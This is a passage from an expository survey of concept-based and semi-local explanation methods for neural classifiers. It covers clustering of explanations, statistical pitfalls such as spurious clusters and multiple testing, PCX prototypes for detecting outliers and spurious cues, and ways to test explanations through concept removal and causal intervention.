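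The second term can separate inputs that have the same explanation but are treated differently by the model. In the function $x_2 \cdot \text{sgn}(x_1)$ from Amoukou and Brunel, the inputs $(-1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ had identical scores, although increasing $x_2$ lowers the output for the first and raises it for the second. Their squared distance is 5, so a large enough $\beta$ would separate them. However, the term could also separate the captioned tractors in the field from those in the barn, which the network recognises for the same reason.

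Haedecke, Akila and von Rüden (2026) applied CEC to tabular and text data in *Global Properties from Local Explanations with Concept Explanation Clusters*, and report that it efficiently identified both frequent and rare decision patterns. Haedecke's doctoral thesis, *Linking Local and Global Explanations for a Human-Centered Model Understanding* (2026), describes concepts at two levels. Some concepts applied to a class within a region of the data, such as a focus on a specific product. Within these, individual clusters had sub-concepts, each about a different aspect of the product. In reviews of headphones, for example, one cluster might depend on words about sound and another on words about battery life.

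The frequent patterns describe how the model usually reaches a label, while the rare ones may reveal a weakness that has little effect on overall accuracy. Haedecke also analysed outlier clusters and misclassified inputs, and reports that this gave valuable insights into the models' weaknesses.

Clusters can help an analyst understand a model's errors. Suppose a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 reviews, and 20 of these errors fall into a cluster of 40 reviews that mention a competitor's product. The error rate is 50% in this cluster and about 3% elsewhere. An analyst who read only the 50 errors might notice the competitor's name, but would not know how often the model handles such reviews correctly. The cluster also includes the 20 reviews that the model classified correctly, so the analyst can compare them with the errors.

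Haedecke and colleagues propose CEC for AI assessments, in which analysts check whether an AI system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. They cite regulation such as the EU AI Act and the search for hidden weaknesses as reasons for such assessments. With CEC, analysts could review one description per cluster instead of thousands of local explanations, and examine individual cases only where the description seems suspicious.

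The thesis also presents ScrutinAI, a tool that works in the opposite direction. Analysts start with an overview of the data, the predictions and additional information about each input, then narrow their search to groups and individual cases. In two case studies from the car industry, analysts found systematic weaknesses, such as poor performance for objects of certain sizes. ScrutinAI depends on the properties recorded in the data and the analyst's ideas, whereas CEC can find a group that nobody has labelled.

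The CEC experiments used standard datasets, which makes them easier to compare with other research, but nobody has a list of the decision patterns that a model trained on such data contains. If all the reviews in a cluster are about headphones, the cluster's description will sound plausible even if the model has no separate way of handling headphone reviews.

### Clusters that do not exist

Many clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the data contain any. For example, k-means will always divide the data in two if it is set to find two clusters. In the horse experiment, the eigenvalues for the neural network's heatmaps indicated a single cluster, but the algorithm still assigned the heatmaps to several, which appear in different colours in the published plot. Lapuschkin and colleagues correctly interpreted the plot as one continuous cloud, but a reader who looked only at the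 colours could have concluded that the network had several strategies for horses.

The usual measures of cluster quality can look convincing even when the inputs form no separate groups. Suppose the attribution of the caption in 100 photographs is spread evenly between 0 and 1. k-means will split the photographs near 0.5. The variance of all the values is $1/12$ and the variance within each half is $1/48$, so the split removes 75% of the variance. A random split into two groups would remove only about 1% on average. The k-means split removes much more because the algorithm used the attributions to choose the groups.

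A significance test on the same attributions is just as misleading. The averages of the two halves are 0.25 and 0.75, and the standard deviation within each half is about 0.144. With 50 photographs in each, the t statistic is

$$t = \frac{0.75 - 0.25}{0.144\,\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50}} \approx 17 ,$$

which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a difference. Here it only confirms that the algorithm put low values in one group and high values in the other.

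Plots provide little independent evidence either. SpRAy studies often display clusters with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that similar ones are close together. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their plots from the same graph that produced the clusters, so some agreement was inevitable. *Beyond explaining* reduces SHAP values to two dimensions and then clusters the result. Any such reduction distorts some distances, so a gap on the plane may not exist in the original explanations.

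Evenly spread attributions can still be useful. An auditor needs to know if the caption matters a great deal in some photographs and little in others. But if the network's reliance on the caption varies gradually, it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has two distinct ways of recognising tractors.

### Resampling, held-out data and changed settings

One check is to cluster random subsets of the inputs and see whether the same pairs keep ending up together, as in the study of cars' fuel consumption. Clusters in a round cloud of points tend to fail this check, because the dividing line falls at a different angle each time. But the evenly spread attributions would pass, since k-means would split them near 0.5 in almost every subset. Failing the check is a good reason to reject clusters, but they can pass without being separate. Resampling can also wrongly reject a rare cluster.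 If a cue appears in six photographs, a random half of the inputs contains only three of them on average.

An investigator can check whether an eigengap is unusual by generating artificial explanations from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. If SpRAy often produces an equally large gap on the artificial explanations, the real gap is weak evidence of separate clusters.

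Held-out data provide a stronger check. The investigator finds the clusters in one half of the photographs and writes down the suspected reason, such as "the caption raises the tractor score". The investigator then assigns each photograph in the other half to the nearest cluster, paints over the captions and measures how much the tractor scores fall. Painting over an equally large area elsewhere shows how much of the fall is due to the editing itself. The test is not circular, because the algorithm did not use these changes in score to form the clusters. The tests of image borders in photographs without aeroplanes were similar, since those photographs had not been used to find the aeroplane cluster.

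The result should also hold under reasonable changes in settings. In the SpRAy experiments, heatmaps of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave the same qualitative results as those of 20 × 20. Replacing the links between neighbours with actual distances changed the eigenvalues only slightly. Similar checks should vary the number of clusters, the number of neighbours and the method of local explanation.

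One can also change the model. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) trained three classifiers on simulated data in which one class had two subgroups. It clustered the SHAP vectors of one classifier and applied the cluster labels to the vectors of all three. The same two subgroups were visible in each set of vectors and matched the rule that generated the data.

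Agreement between models is good evidence that the subgroups exist in the data, but it is a poor requirement when looking for the faults of one particular model. The caption clusters were real even though they appeared for the Fisher vector classifier and not for the neural network. To find one model's faults, an investigator should keep the model fixed and vary the inputs and the clustering.

### Testing many clusters

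Even a valid test will produce false findings if an investigator repeats it often enough. Suppose a model has no spurious cues, and an investigator tests one suspected cue in each of 20 classes at the 5% significance level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64 .$$

The investigator is therefore more likely than not to report a cue that doesn't exist. Five clusters with four candidate concepts each would also give 20 comparisons. Running one test for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet challenge would produce 50 false findings on average.

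The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one has to be significant at the 0.25% level, and the probability of any false finding falls to $1 - 0.9975^{20} \approx 0.049$. The correction also works if the tests are dependent, as they commonly are when clusters share images or concepts are correlated. But it makes real effects harder to detect, especially in small clusters.

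Holding out half the data allows a less strict threshold. The investigator can examine all 20 comparisons in the first half, choose the two most suspicious and test only those in the second half. Each then needs a p-value of at most 2.5% instead of 0.25%. The investigator has to choose the two before looking at the second half, and should report how many comparisons they examined in the first.

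## Finding sub-concepts, confused concepts and edge cases

Researchers who use a single concept vector for "car" assume that the network represents all cars in much the same way. They can test this assumption by computing a separate vector for each photograph and looking for clusters among the vectors. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) calls these vectors local concept embeddings. Each embedding is local because it describes one image, while a cluster of similar embeddings gives a semi-local description of a sub-concept.

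### One vector per image

The method requires a mask $m$ for each image $x$, with $m_{ij} = 1$ at pixels that belong to the concept and 0 elsewhere. A layer of the network produces one activation map $A_k(x)$ per channel, and the method resizes these maps and the mask to 100 × 100. It then looks for weights $v_k$ with which a weighted sum of the maps reproduces the mask. The predicted mask is

$$s_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\sum_k v_k\, A_k(x)_{ij}\Big),$$

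and the best weights maximise

$$\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\alpha\, s_{ij}\, m_{ij} + (1-\alpha)(1-s_{ij})(1-m_{ij})\Big], \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{|m|}{hw},$$

where $|m|$ is the number of concept pixels and $hw$ the number of all pixels. (The paper prints this expression as a loss to minimise, but it grows as the masks agree, so its sign has to be reversed.) The first term rewards high values on the concept and the second rewards low values elsewhere. If a car covers 5% of the image, each of its pixels has a weight of 0.95 and each background pixel a weight of 0.05, so the car and the background count equally in total.

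Net2Vec, an earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi, sums the same objective over all images of the concept, which gives one vector for all cars. Training Net2Vec on small random samples would not reveal rare sub-concepts either. If 10 of 100 photographs show distant cars, a random sample of ten has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing at least seven of them.

A local vector also depends on the background, because it only has to separate the concept from the rest of one image. If a cat is on a sofa, fluffiness may be enough to separate the two. If a dog lies next to the cat, the vector has to use features that distinguish cats from dogs. Two photographs of the same cat can therefore have quite different vectors.

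Mikriukov and colleagues used three datasets:

- MS COCO, with 3,212 masks for 19 concepts such as people, vehicles and animals
- PASCAL VOC, with 2,147 masks for 20 concepts
- 165 photographs of capybaras, an animal that the networks had not encountered in training.

They tested six networks. MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN classify whole images, while YOLOv5 and DETR locate objects within them. To measure how well a predicted mask matched the real one, they divided the number of pixels the masks shared by the number covered by at least one of them. On 950 COCO images, this ratio, the intersection over union, averaged between 0.55 and 0.77 in every tested layer of five networks. SWIN reached 0.65 and 0.58 in its last two tested layers, but in the first, the method failed completely for 96.7% of the images.

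A good match does not guarantee that the vector is meaningful. A layer of ViT has 768 channels but only 196 positions in the image, so many different vectors can reproduce the same mask. Mikriukov and colleagues start every calculation from zeros, so the result is repeatable, but it is still only one of the possible vectors. More reassuringly, the vectors remained correlated with the originals after they added random noise to the images with a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum pixel value. The average correlation was between 0.47 and 0.85, depending on the network and layer.

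### Near and distant cars

Mikriukov and colleagues looked for sub-concepts by clustering all the vectors for one concept. Their main algorithm starts with each vector in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose union increases the variance least. The merges form a tree, which the user cuts at some height. The average vector of each resulting branch can then predict masks in new images.

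For "car", this method found separate clusters for near, mid-distance and distant cars in YOLOv5 and DETR. In the four classifiers, it found only near and mid-distance cars. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifiers learned from photographs dominated by one object and their deeper layers have low resolution. Vectors for "person" formed clusters by distance, pose and activity, including tennis, skiing and surfing.

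Some of these clusters may reflect backgrounds more than people. A surfer's vector has to separate a person from water and a skier's has to separate a person from snow, so the vectors could differ even if the network represented both people identically. The researchers also chose the height of the cut by hand. The split of "car" by distance is more convincing because it appeared in two very different detectors.

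An investigator can use these sub-concepts to check a driving system. If distant cars form their own cluster, the investigator can measure separately how often the network misses them.

### Cars, trucks and buses

If the vectors for two concepts overlap, the network may not distinguish the concepts clearly. To measure this overlap, Mikriukov and colleagues cluster the vectors for all concepts together and calculate the purity of the clusters, which is the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. For example, a cluster of 30 cars, 15 trucks and 5 buses has a purity of 0.6. The table shows the highest purity among the tested layers of each network.

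| Network | Task | MS COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Classification | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet | Classification | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| ViT | Classification | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| SWIN | Classification | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| YOLOv5 | Detection | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| DETR | Detection | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The researchers attribute the higher purity on PASCAL VOC to its simpler scenes. The number of clusters may also contribute, since they obtained about 25 to 28 on PASCAL VOC and only 18 to 21 on COCO, and smaller clusters tend to be purer. Low purity does not mean that a network often mislabels objects. The vectors describe how to separate an object from its background, and the features that separate a car from a road may be similar to those that separate a truck from the same road.

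Cars, trucks and buses overlapped in all six networks, as did buses and trains, and cats and dogs. The researchers found two causes in the vehicle clusters. In some photographs, the dataset labelled the same vehicle twice, as a car and as a truck, so the two masks produced nearly the same vector. "Truck" also covered vans, pickups and articulated lorries, which look quite different. The first problem requires corrected labels, and splitting "truck" into narrower categories could help with the second.

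Their other measure, pairwise separation, is very sensitive to such labelling errors. It is the smallest distance between a vector of one concept and a vector of the other, divided by the largest distance within the two sets combined. A single vehicle with both labels can therefore bring the separation of "car" and "truck" close to zero, even if all the other vectors lie far apart.

An alternative is the overlap ratio, the share of trucks whose vector is closer to that of some car than to that of any other truck. One duplicate hardly affects this ratio, but it depends on the number of images. In this test, trucks overlapped with cars more than with any other concept, and the dataset contained more cars than anything except people. With more cars, a given truck is more likely to resemble one of them.

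### Isolated vectors

To find unusual examples of a concept, Mikriukov and colleagues add up the distances from each vector to all the others for the same concept:

$$D(v) = \sum_{v' \ne v} \lVert v - v' \rVert .$$

The images with the largest totals included a capybara whose mask contained only its outline, a person with only a hand visible, and blurred or distorted photographs of cats. Others showed the concept next to something similar, such as a cat and a dog on the same sofa. The capybara's incomplete mask is an error in the data, not evidence about the network, so an investigator should check the masks first.

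A vector's total distance to all the others doesn't show whether it is isolated or part of a small cluster. Suppose 95 vectors lie at almost the same point and five others lie together at a distance of 1. Each of the five has a total of about 95, and each of the 95 has a total of about 5. A single vector at a distance of 1 from the large group would have about the same total as each of the five. But the five could represent a sub-concept that the network handles well, while the single vector has no similar examples.

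Mikriukov and colleagues suggest fitting a Gaussian mixture to the vectors, which would treat the two situations differently. They leave open whether the network makes more mistakes on images with isolated vectors.

### The cost in accuracy

A local vector reproduces the mask of its own image better than any general vector, but it isn't meant for other images. Averages of local vectors were therefore compared with Net2Vec on COCO. The average over all images of a concept produced less accurate masks than Net2Vec and performed about as well as a version of Net2Vec restricted to 16 channels.

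The averages of individual clusters matched Net2Vec or did slightly better. However, this comparison used the best-matching cluster for each image, which gave the cluster averages an advantage over Net2Vec's single vector. The results suggest that replacing Net2Vec with a single average reduces accuracy, but that several cluster averages can avoid most of this loss if there is a reliable way to choose between them.

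The clusters may be worth some loss of accuracy because they can reveal sub-concepts, which a single vector cannot. Concept activation regions can also include several clusters, but they have a boundary around the concept, whereas distributions can overlap. The main practical drawback is that someone has to outline the concept in every image.

### Prototypes of a class's reasons

Local concept embeddings show how a network represents a concept, but not whether it uses the concept in a prediction. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) studies the distribution of concept relevances instead. Its method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), treats channels as concepts and uses relevance propagation to calculate how much each channel contributed to an image's class score. This gives each image a list of relevances $\nu$, rescaled so that their absolute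 values add up to 1.

For each class $k$, PCX collects these lists for the training images and fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves:

$$p_k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 .$$

Each component $i$ represents a typical way of recognising the class. Its weight $\lambda_i$ is roughly the share of images that belong to it, its centre $\mu_i$ is the prototype, and $\Sigma_i$ describes how the relevances vary around the centre. There may be no image with exactly the relevances $\mu_i$, so PCX shows the user the closest training image. For example, prototypes of "hen" in EfficientNet showed brown, white and black hens.

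For a new image, PCX calculates the log-likelihood $\log p_k(\nu)$ for the predicted class. A low value means the network reached its prediction in an unusual way. The difference $\nu - \mu_i$ from the nearest prototype shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. In one photograph of a flamingo, "water" was more relevant than in the prototype and "red colour" was less relevant.

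An image can also be unusual because of a combination of concepts. Suppose the relevances of "eye" and "beak" normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If "eye" is one standard deviation above its average and "beak" one below, neither is remarkable, but the squared distance from the prototype is

$$\frac{1^2 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 1 \times (-1) + (-1)^2}{1 - 0.9^2} = 20 .$$

If both were one standard deviation above average, it would be only about 1. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ contains this information, which we would lose by just comparing each concept with its average.

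### A rare input and an edge case

Suppose 90% of tractors in the training data have wheels and 10% run on tracks, and consider the relevances of just these two concepts, "wheels" and "tracks". The common component has its centre at (0.8, 0.1) and the rare one at (0.2, 0.7). In both components, each relevance has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two vary independently. The squared distance from a centre is then

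$$d_i^2 = \frac{(\nu_1 - \mu_{i1})^2 + (\nu_2 - \mu_{i2})^2}{0.1^2} .$$

The table compares a typical wheeled tractor, a typical tracked tractor, and a half-track, which has wheels at the front and tracks at the back. The last column shows the squared distance when a single bell curve describes all tractors.

| Input | Distance² from common prototype | Distance² from rare prototype | Log-likelihood | Distance² with a single curve |
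|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, (0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 72 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Tracked, (0.2, 0.7) | 72 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| Half-track, (0.5, 0.4) | 18 | 18 | −6.2 | 1.5 |

The tracked tractor is rare, but the training data contain many others like it. The half-track is an edge case because it lies far from both prototypes. Only about one in 8,000 members of a component would be that far from its centre.

The single curve wrongly makes the half-track look ordinary and the tracked tractor look like an outlier. Its centre, at (0.74, 0.16), is close to the wheeled tractors, but the curve stretches towards the tracked ones, so it also covers the gap between the two groups, where there are hardly any tractors. The search for edge cases should therefore begin with the clusters.

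### How well the score detects outliers

Dreyer and colleagues tested PCX on three networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. In one experiment, they fitted a mixture with eight components to images of eight related animal classes, such as eight species of bird, and then tried to detect images from five other classes of the same family. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random outlier is scored as more unusual than a random ordinary image, which would be 50% for guessing.

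PCX reached 70.9%, 78.8% and 82.8% in the three networks, averaged over layers. The same procedure with activations instead of relevances reached at most 60.8%. Assigning images to the correct one of the eight classes was also more accurate with relevances (56.4% to 71.3%) than with activations (at most 41.6%). Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Concept relevances therefore separate kinds of decision better than activations do, although the kinds in this test were simply different classes.

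A second experiment used images from unrelated datasets, such as textures shown to a network trained on birds. The table gives the average AUC over the three networks and four unrelated datasets.

| Method | CUB-200 (birds) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy (combines all class scores) | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
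| PCX, distance to prototype | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX did best on birds, and the energy method did slightly better on the other two. The energy method's average on birds is lowered by one very poor result, an AUC of 47.7% for EfficientNet on one of the unrelated datasets. So PCX is about as good at this task as methods designed for it, and it can also show which concepts made an image unusual. But these tests used only one component per class, so they do not show whether several prototypes help to detect unfamiliar images.

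The covariance matrices are hard to estimate in practice. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, but the bird dataset has only about 30 training images per class. Computing the likelihood requires inverting the matrix, and a matrix estimated from so few images cannot be inverted without a correction. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with little data. Adding components makes this worse because each one has fewer images, and the prototypes varied more between subsets of the data when more prototypes were used.

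### Four reasons for an unusual score

A low likelihood can have several causes, and each calls for a different response:

- The image may show a rare but valid case. Dreyer and colleagues found a low likelihood for a bald eagle on display in a room. The network recognised it correctly, but without the usual relevance of the beak and surroundings. The remedy, if any, is to collect more such images.
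- The network may have used a spurious cue. In a photograph of an ostrich behind a fence, the fence was highly relevant to the prediction "ostrich". Here the prediction was correct, but the network might also see an ostrich behind the fence when there is none.
- The label may be wrong. In the training data for "tiger cat", a type of domestic cat, some photographs show tigers. Someone has to correct the label, and it would be a mistake to treat the tigers as difficult cats.
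- The input may be unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a room given to a network that recognises birds. The system should then withhold its prediction, since none of the classes apply.

The score alone is not enough to distinguish these causes because it reduces the relevances to one number. Suppose four images in the tractor example all have relevances of (0.5, 0.4), and therefore a log-likelihood of −6.2. The first shows a half-track, and the second shows a military tank on a wheeled trailer, labelled "tractor". The third is distorted and happens to activate both concepts. In the fourth, the second concept is "caption" instead of "tracks", and part of a caption is visible.

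If the concepts have accurate names, the differences from the prototypes narrow down the possibilities. An unusual amount of "fence" suggests a spurious cue, while an unusual amount of "tracks" suggests a rare design. But the half-track, the mislabelled tank and the distorted image would still differ from the prototypes in the same way. An investigator has to look at the image and its label to tell them apart. To confirm a spurious cue, the investigator also has to remove it from the image and check whether the prediction changes.

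A low likelihood is also not evidence that the prediction is wrong. The network correctly classified the eagle, the ostrich, and an ambulance in a very low-resolution photograph, where "blur" was unusually relevant. These are selected examples, so they cannot show how often unusual reasons lead to errors.

### Spurious cues that look ordinary

An outlier score measures how common a reason is, not whether it is a good one. If enough training images contain a spurious cue, the mixture can include a separate component for them, and images near that component's centre will have a high likelihood.

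The tractor example shows how few of these images a threshold would catch. If "tracks" is replaced with "caption", 100 of the 1,000 training photographs form a component around a spurious cue. The log-likelihood at the centre of this component is lower than at the centre of the common one by $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. An auditor who examines the 1% of photographs with the lowest likelihood would expect to see five with a caption and five without. The other 95 captioned photographs would pass as normal, although the auditor might notice that captions are more common among the flagged photographs than in the whole class. The source captions in the horse photographs could have escaped detection in the same way.

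Dreyer and colleagues found several such cues by examining the prototypes as well as the outliers. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most relevant concept in the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark covering the whole image. White wolves behind fences and tennis balls with dogs also had their own prototypes. An outlier score would not flag typical examples of these groups.

Mislabelled images can also appear typical of a class if there are enough of them. The "tiger cat" class contained enough tigers to form a prototype. A correctly labelled tiger cat, asleep on a blanket with a jaguar pattern, was marked as unusual by its low likelihood, and its nearest prototype was a tiger.

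Whether a group counts as unusual can depend on how many components the user chooses. Some of the "carton" photographs showed cats sitting in boxes, and the network used features of the cats as evidence for a carton. These photographs formed a cluster of outliers with one component, but had their own prototype with eight. The network gave many of these photographs a high probability of showing a carton, so its confidence would not have revealed the problem.

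A spurious cue can even keep PCX from flagging an unfamiliar input. VGG-16 labelled a blurry photograph from an unrelated dataset "Windsor tie", and PCX did not flag it based on its likelihood. Many training images of Windsor ties had a low resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with ties. Comparing the photograph with the prototype exposed this flaw, because "blur" was the most relevant concept in both.

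An investigator should therefore inspect every prototype before using the score, and repeat the inspection with different numbers of components. This is feasible for a single class with eight prototypes, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have 8,000.

### Comparing typical and atypical images directly

A more recent method tests whether a network responds more strongly to some members of a class than to others. Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025), in *Unpacking "Baby"*, first cluster images of one class by their activations, using images that the network did not train on. They then combine four images from two of the clusters into a 2 × 2 mosaic and pass it through the network. Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's activation maps by the gradients of the class score, produces a heatmap of the evidence for the class. If $R(x)$ is the sum of the heatmap over image $x$, the dominance of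 cluster $i$ over cluster $j$ in the mosaic is

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{x \in i} R(x)}{\sum_{x \in i} R(x) + \sum_{x \in j} R(x)} .$$

If the heatmap values add up to 30 on images from the first cluster and 10 on images from the second, the dominance is 0.75. The method averages this value over 25 mosaics and tests whether it differs from 0.5. It then ranks the clusters and counts how many training images correspond to each.

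Clusters with low dominance tended to have far fewer training images, which supports the idea that a network responds less strongly to members of a class that were rare in its training data. Santos and colleagues also found that dominance did not correlate with the class scores or probabilities, so dominance may reveal weak groups that the network's confidence does not.

The association with training data does not show that a shortage of images weakens the heatmap, because rare images may also be harder in other ways. For instance, the object may be small or partly hidden, which could itself weaken the heatmap. One test would be to add training images to a weak cluster, retrain the network and measure whether the cluster's dominance rises. Comparing every pair of clusters also requires a correction for multiple tests.

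Dominance measures how strong the evidence is, so it complements the PCX likelihood, which measures how usual the evidence is. But strong evidence can be spurious too. If photographs of cartons with a watermark dominated those without one, the ranking would place the watermarked group at the top, and only inspecting its images would reveal why.

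## How these explanations are tested

Researchers test concept-based explanations by producing them for networks whose correct explanation they already know, by changing a concept and observing the network's output, or by asking people to use the explanations. A method can pass one kind of test and fail another, because a faithful explanation may confuse people, who may also easily understand an explanation of something the network does not use.

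### Data with a known answer

Researchers who build the data themselves can make a concept matter to one network and not to another. *Best of both worlds* did this with its coloured bars by training one network to predict their orientation and another to predict their colour. Colour should therefore score high in the colour network and near zero in the orientation network. A method that merely detected which concepts an image contains would give both networks the same scores.

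In the orientation network, the integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) for colour was close to 0. ICS for orientation was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones. TCAV found colour significant in two of the three layers.

The other dataset, BAM, supplied the images of objects pasted onto scenes in the earlier comparison of ICS with TCAV. Its 90,000 training images combine ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, balanced so that the scene does not reveal the object. The test uses only images that the network classifies correctly, so the network's mistakes do not count against the explanation.

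In the last layer, ICS separated relevant from irrelevant concepts better than TCAV did. Using 0.5 as the ideal difference between the two networks' TCAV scores is somewhat unfair to TCAV, because the test subtracts the highest of ten scores, which will usually be above 0.5 even if each score is 0.5 on average. The wide spread of the TCAV differences is therefore better evidence against TCAV than their distance from 0.5.

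Tests with a known answer also help researchers find out when a method fails. When the researchers reduced the concept images from 30 to 0.1 per unit in the layer, the ICS difference for the bars fell from 0.45 to 0.15. On BAM, adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept images improved ICS in most layers but did not consistently improve TCAV.

These tests show whether a method can separate relevant concepts from irrelevant ones when the concepts are simple and labeled. Neither dataset contains a group like the captioned tractors, which the network treats differently from the rest of their class, so neither can show whether a semi-local explanation would find such a group. Amoukou and Brunel's artificial functions had such groups, but only in tabular data. For images, researchers could print captions on a tenth of the tractors in the training data. The network might not learn to use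 the captions, so they would then have to check by adding and removing them.

### Removing concepts from the activations

Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary network, but an investigator can remove a concept and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If removing stripes lowers the zebra score by 2 in half of the photographs and doesn't change it in the other half, a predicted drop of 1 matches the average but is wrong for every photograph. The investigator should therefore report the individual changes as well as their average.

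*CRAFT* uses removal to test its ranking of concepts. Its factorisation describes activations by the amounts $U$ of several concept vectors $W$. To rank the concepts, the method multiplies their amounts by random numbers $M_1, \dots, M_r$ between 0 and 1, which produces a varying output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid M_j,\, j \ne i)\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)},$$

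the share of the variation that remains, on average, after fixing the random numbers of all the other concepts. If the ranking is good, the class score should fall quickly when the most important concepts disappear first. On more than 100,000 images, it fell faster with this ranking than with a ranking by TCAV scores.

The Sobol index has an advantage in this comparison because, like the test, it measures the response to shrinking the amounts. The test also starts from the reconstruction $UW$, so it does not measure how much the network relies on what the concepts leave out.

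Removal can also show that a spurious cue is relevant but not decisive. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a safe with a watermark and zeroed the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. They concluded that these channels helped the network but that it could recognise the safe without them. This result applies to one photograph, and they found another example in which the network depended strongly on such a cue.

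Removing one concept at a time can miss concepts that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network labels an image "ship" if it detects a harbour or a bay. In an image with both, removing either one leaves the label unchanged, so neither appears to matter. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that is sufficient to keep the label when other concepts are removed. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the label. In the example, "harbour" and "bay" are each an abductive explanation, and the two together are a contrastive one.

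Proving that a set $X$ is sufficient requires checking the label after removing every possible combination of the remaining concepts. With 20 remaining concepts, there are more than a million combinations. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one check by assuming that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. The assumption fails if a concept counts against the label. For example, an image reduced to "harbour" might keep the label "ship" but change to "truck" when "road" is restored. Canizales and colleagues report evidence that the assumption is reasonable for their networks.

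They then count how often each set occurs in a group of images on which the network behaves the same way, such as all correctly classified ships. This gives a semi-local explanation based on interventions on each image. They report that a few short sets explain most of the images in a group and also apply to new images that produce the same behaviour.

All these tests depend on how cleanly one can remove a concept. If $v$ and $u$ are two concept vectors of length 1, subtracting the component along $v$ changes the amount of $u$ to

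$$a \cdot u - (a \cdot v)(u \cdot v).$$

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a similarity $u \cdot v$ of 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". If an image has an amount of 1 of each, removing "sink" also reduces "toilet" to 0.56, so a change in the output may be due to either concept.

Removing a concept can also create activations that no real image produces. The later layers learned only from the activations of real images, in which the units depend on one another. Suppose two units always have nearly equal activations, and removing a concept changes them from (2, 2) to (2, 0). Each value is ordinary on its own, but the combination is new, so training did not constrain the output for it. Two networks that agree on every real image could therefore give different outputs for this combination. The label might change because the activations are unusual rather than because the concept is missing.

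Editing the image can cause the same problem, and *CRAFT* warns of such artefacts in ACE's filled-in segments. One control is to remove random directions instead of the concept, moving the activations by the same distance, and check that the output changes less. Another is to measure how far the edited activations lie from those of real images.

### Concepts that predict an output and concepts that produce it

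Glasses are more common among older people, so they could help someone predict that a classifier will label a face "old". But the classifier might respond only to wrinkles and grey hair, in which case putting glasses on a young person would not change the label. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, distinguish these cases by combining three parts:

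- a causal model of how the concepts influence one another
- a generator that produces an image from the concepts and all the remaining information
- the network that they want to explain.

Their interventions set a concept to a chosen value without changing its causes. Giving a person glasses leaves the person's age unchanged, whereas making the person older also makes glasses and grey hair more likely. The generator then produces the altered image, and the network classifies it. Their main measure is the probability of sufficiency. For a label $\hat y$ and a concept $c$ that are both absent, it is

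$$P\big(\hat y_{\text{do}(c=1)} = 1 \;\big|\; c = 0,\ \hat y = 0\big),$$

the probability that adding the concept would produce the label. The value for a group is the average over its members, so the same measure gives local and semi-local explanations.

Bjøru and colleagues tested these explanations on photographs of celebrities' faces and a classifier that labels people young or old. Among people it labelled young, adding glasses changed the label with a probability of 0.002, compared with 0.318 for grey hair and 0.972 for making the person old. The value for grey hair averages two quite different rates, since giving them grey hair changed the label for 58.0% of the 519 men but only 18.1% of the 986 women.

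Even a value near 1 for the group may not hold for every member. For one woman, making her look old changed the label with a probability of only 0.121. The classifier still labelled her aged face young unless she also had grey hair or glasses. Glasses could therefore affect the label when combined with other signs of age, although they had almost no effect alone.

A comparison with TCAV used an attractiveness classifier. The table gives the results for arched eyebrows among people the classifier had labelled unattractive. TCAV measures the share of people for whom a small step towards the change raises the "attractive" score.

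| Change | Group | TCAV score | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding arched eyebrows | Women | 0.995 | 0.034 |
| Adding arched eyebrows | Men | 0.977 | 0.003 |
| Removing arched eyebrows | Women | 0.011 | 0.085 |
| Removing arched eyebrows | Men | 0.011 | 0.214 |

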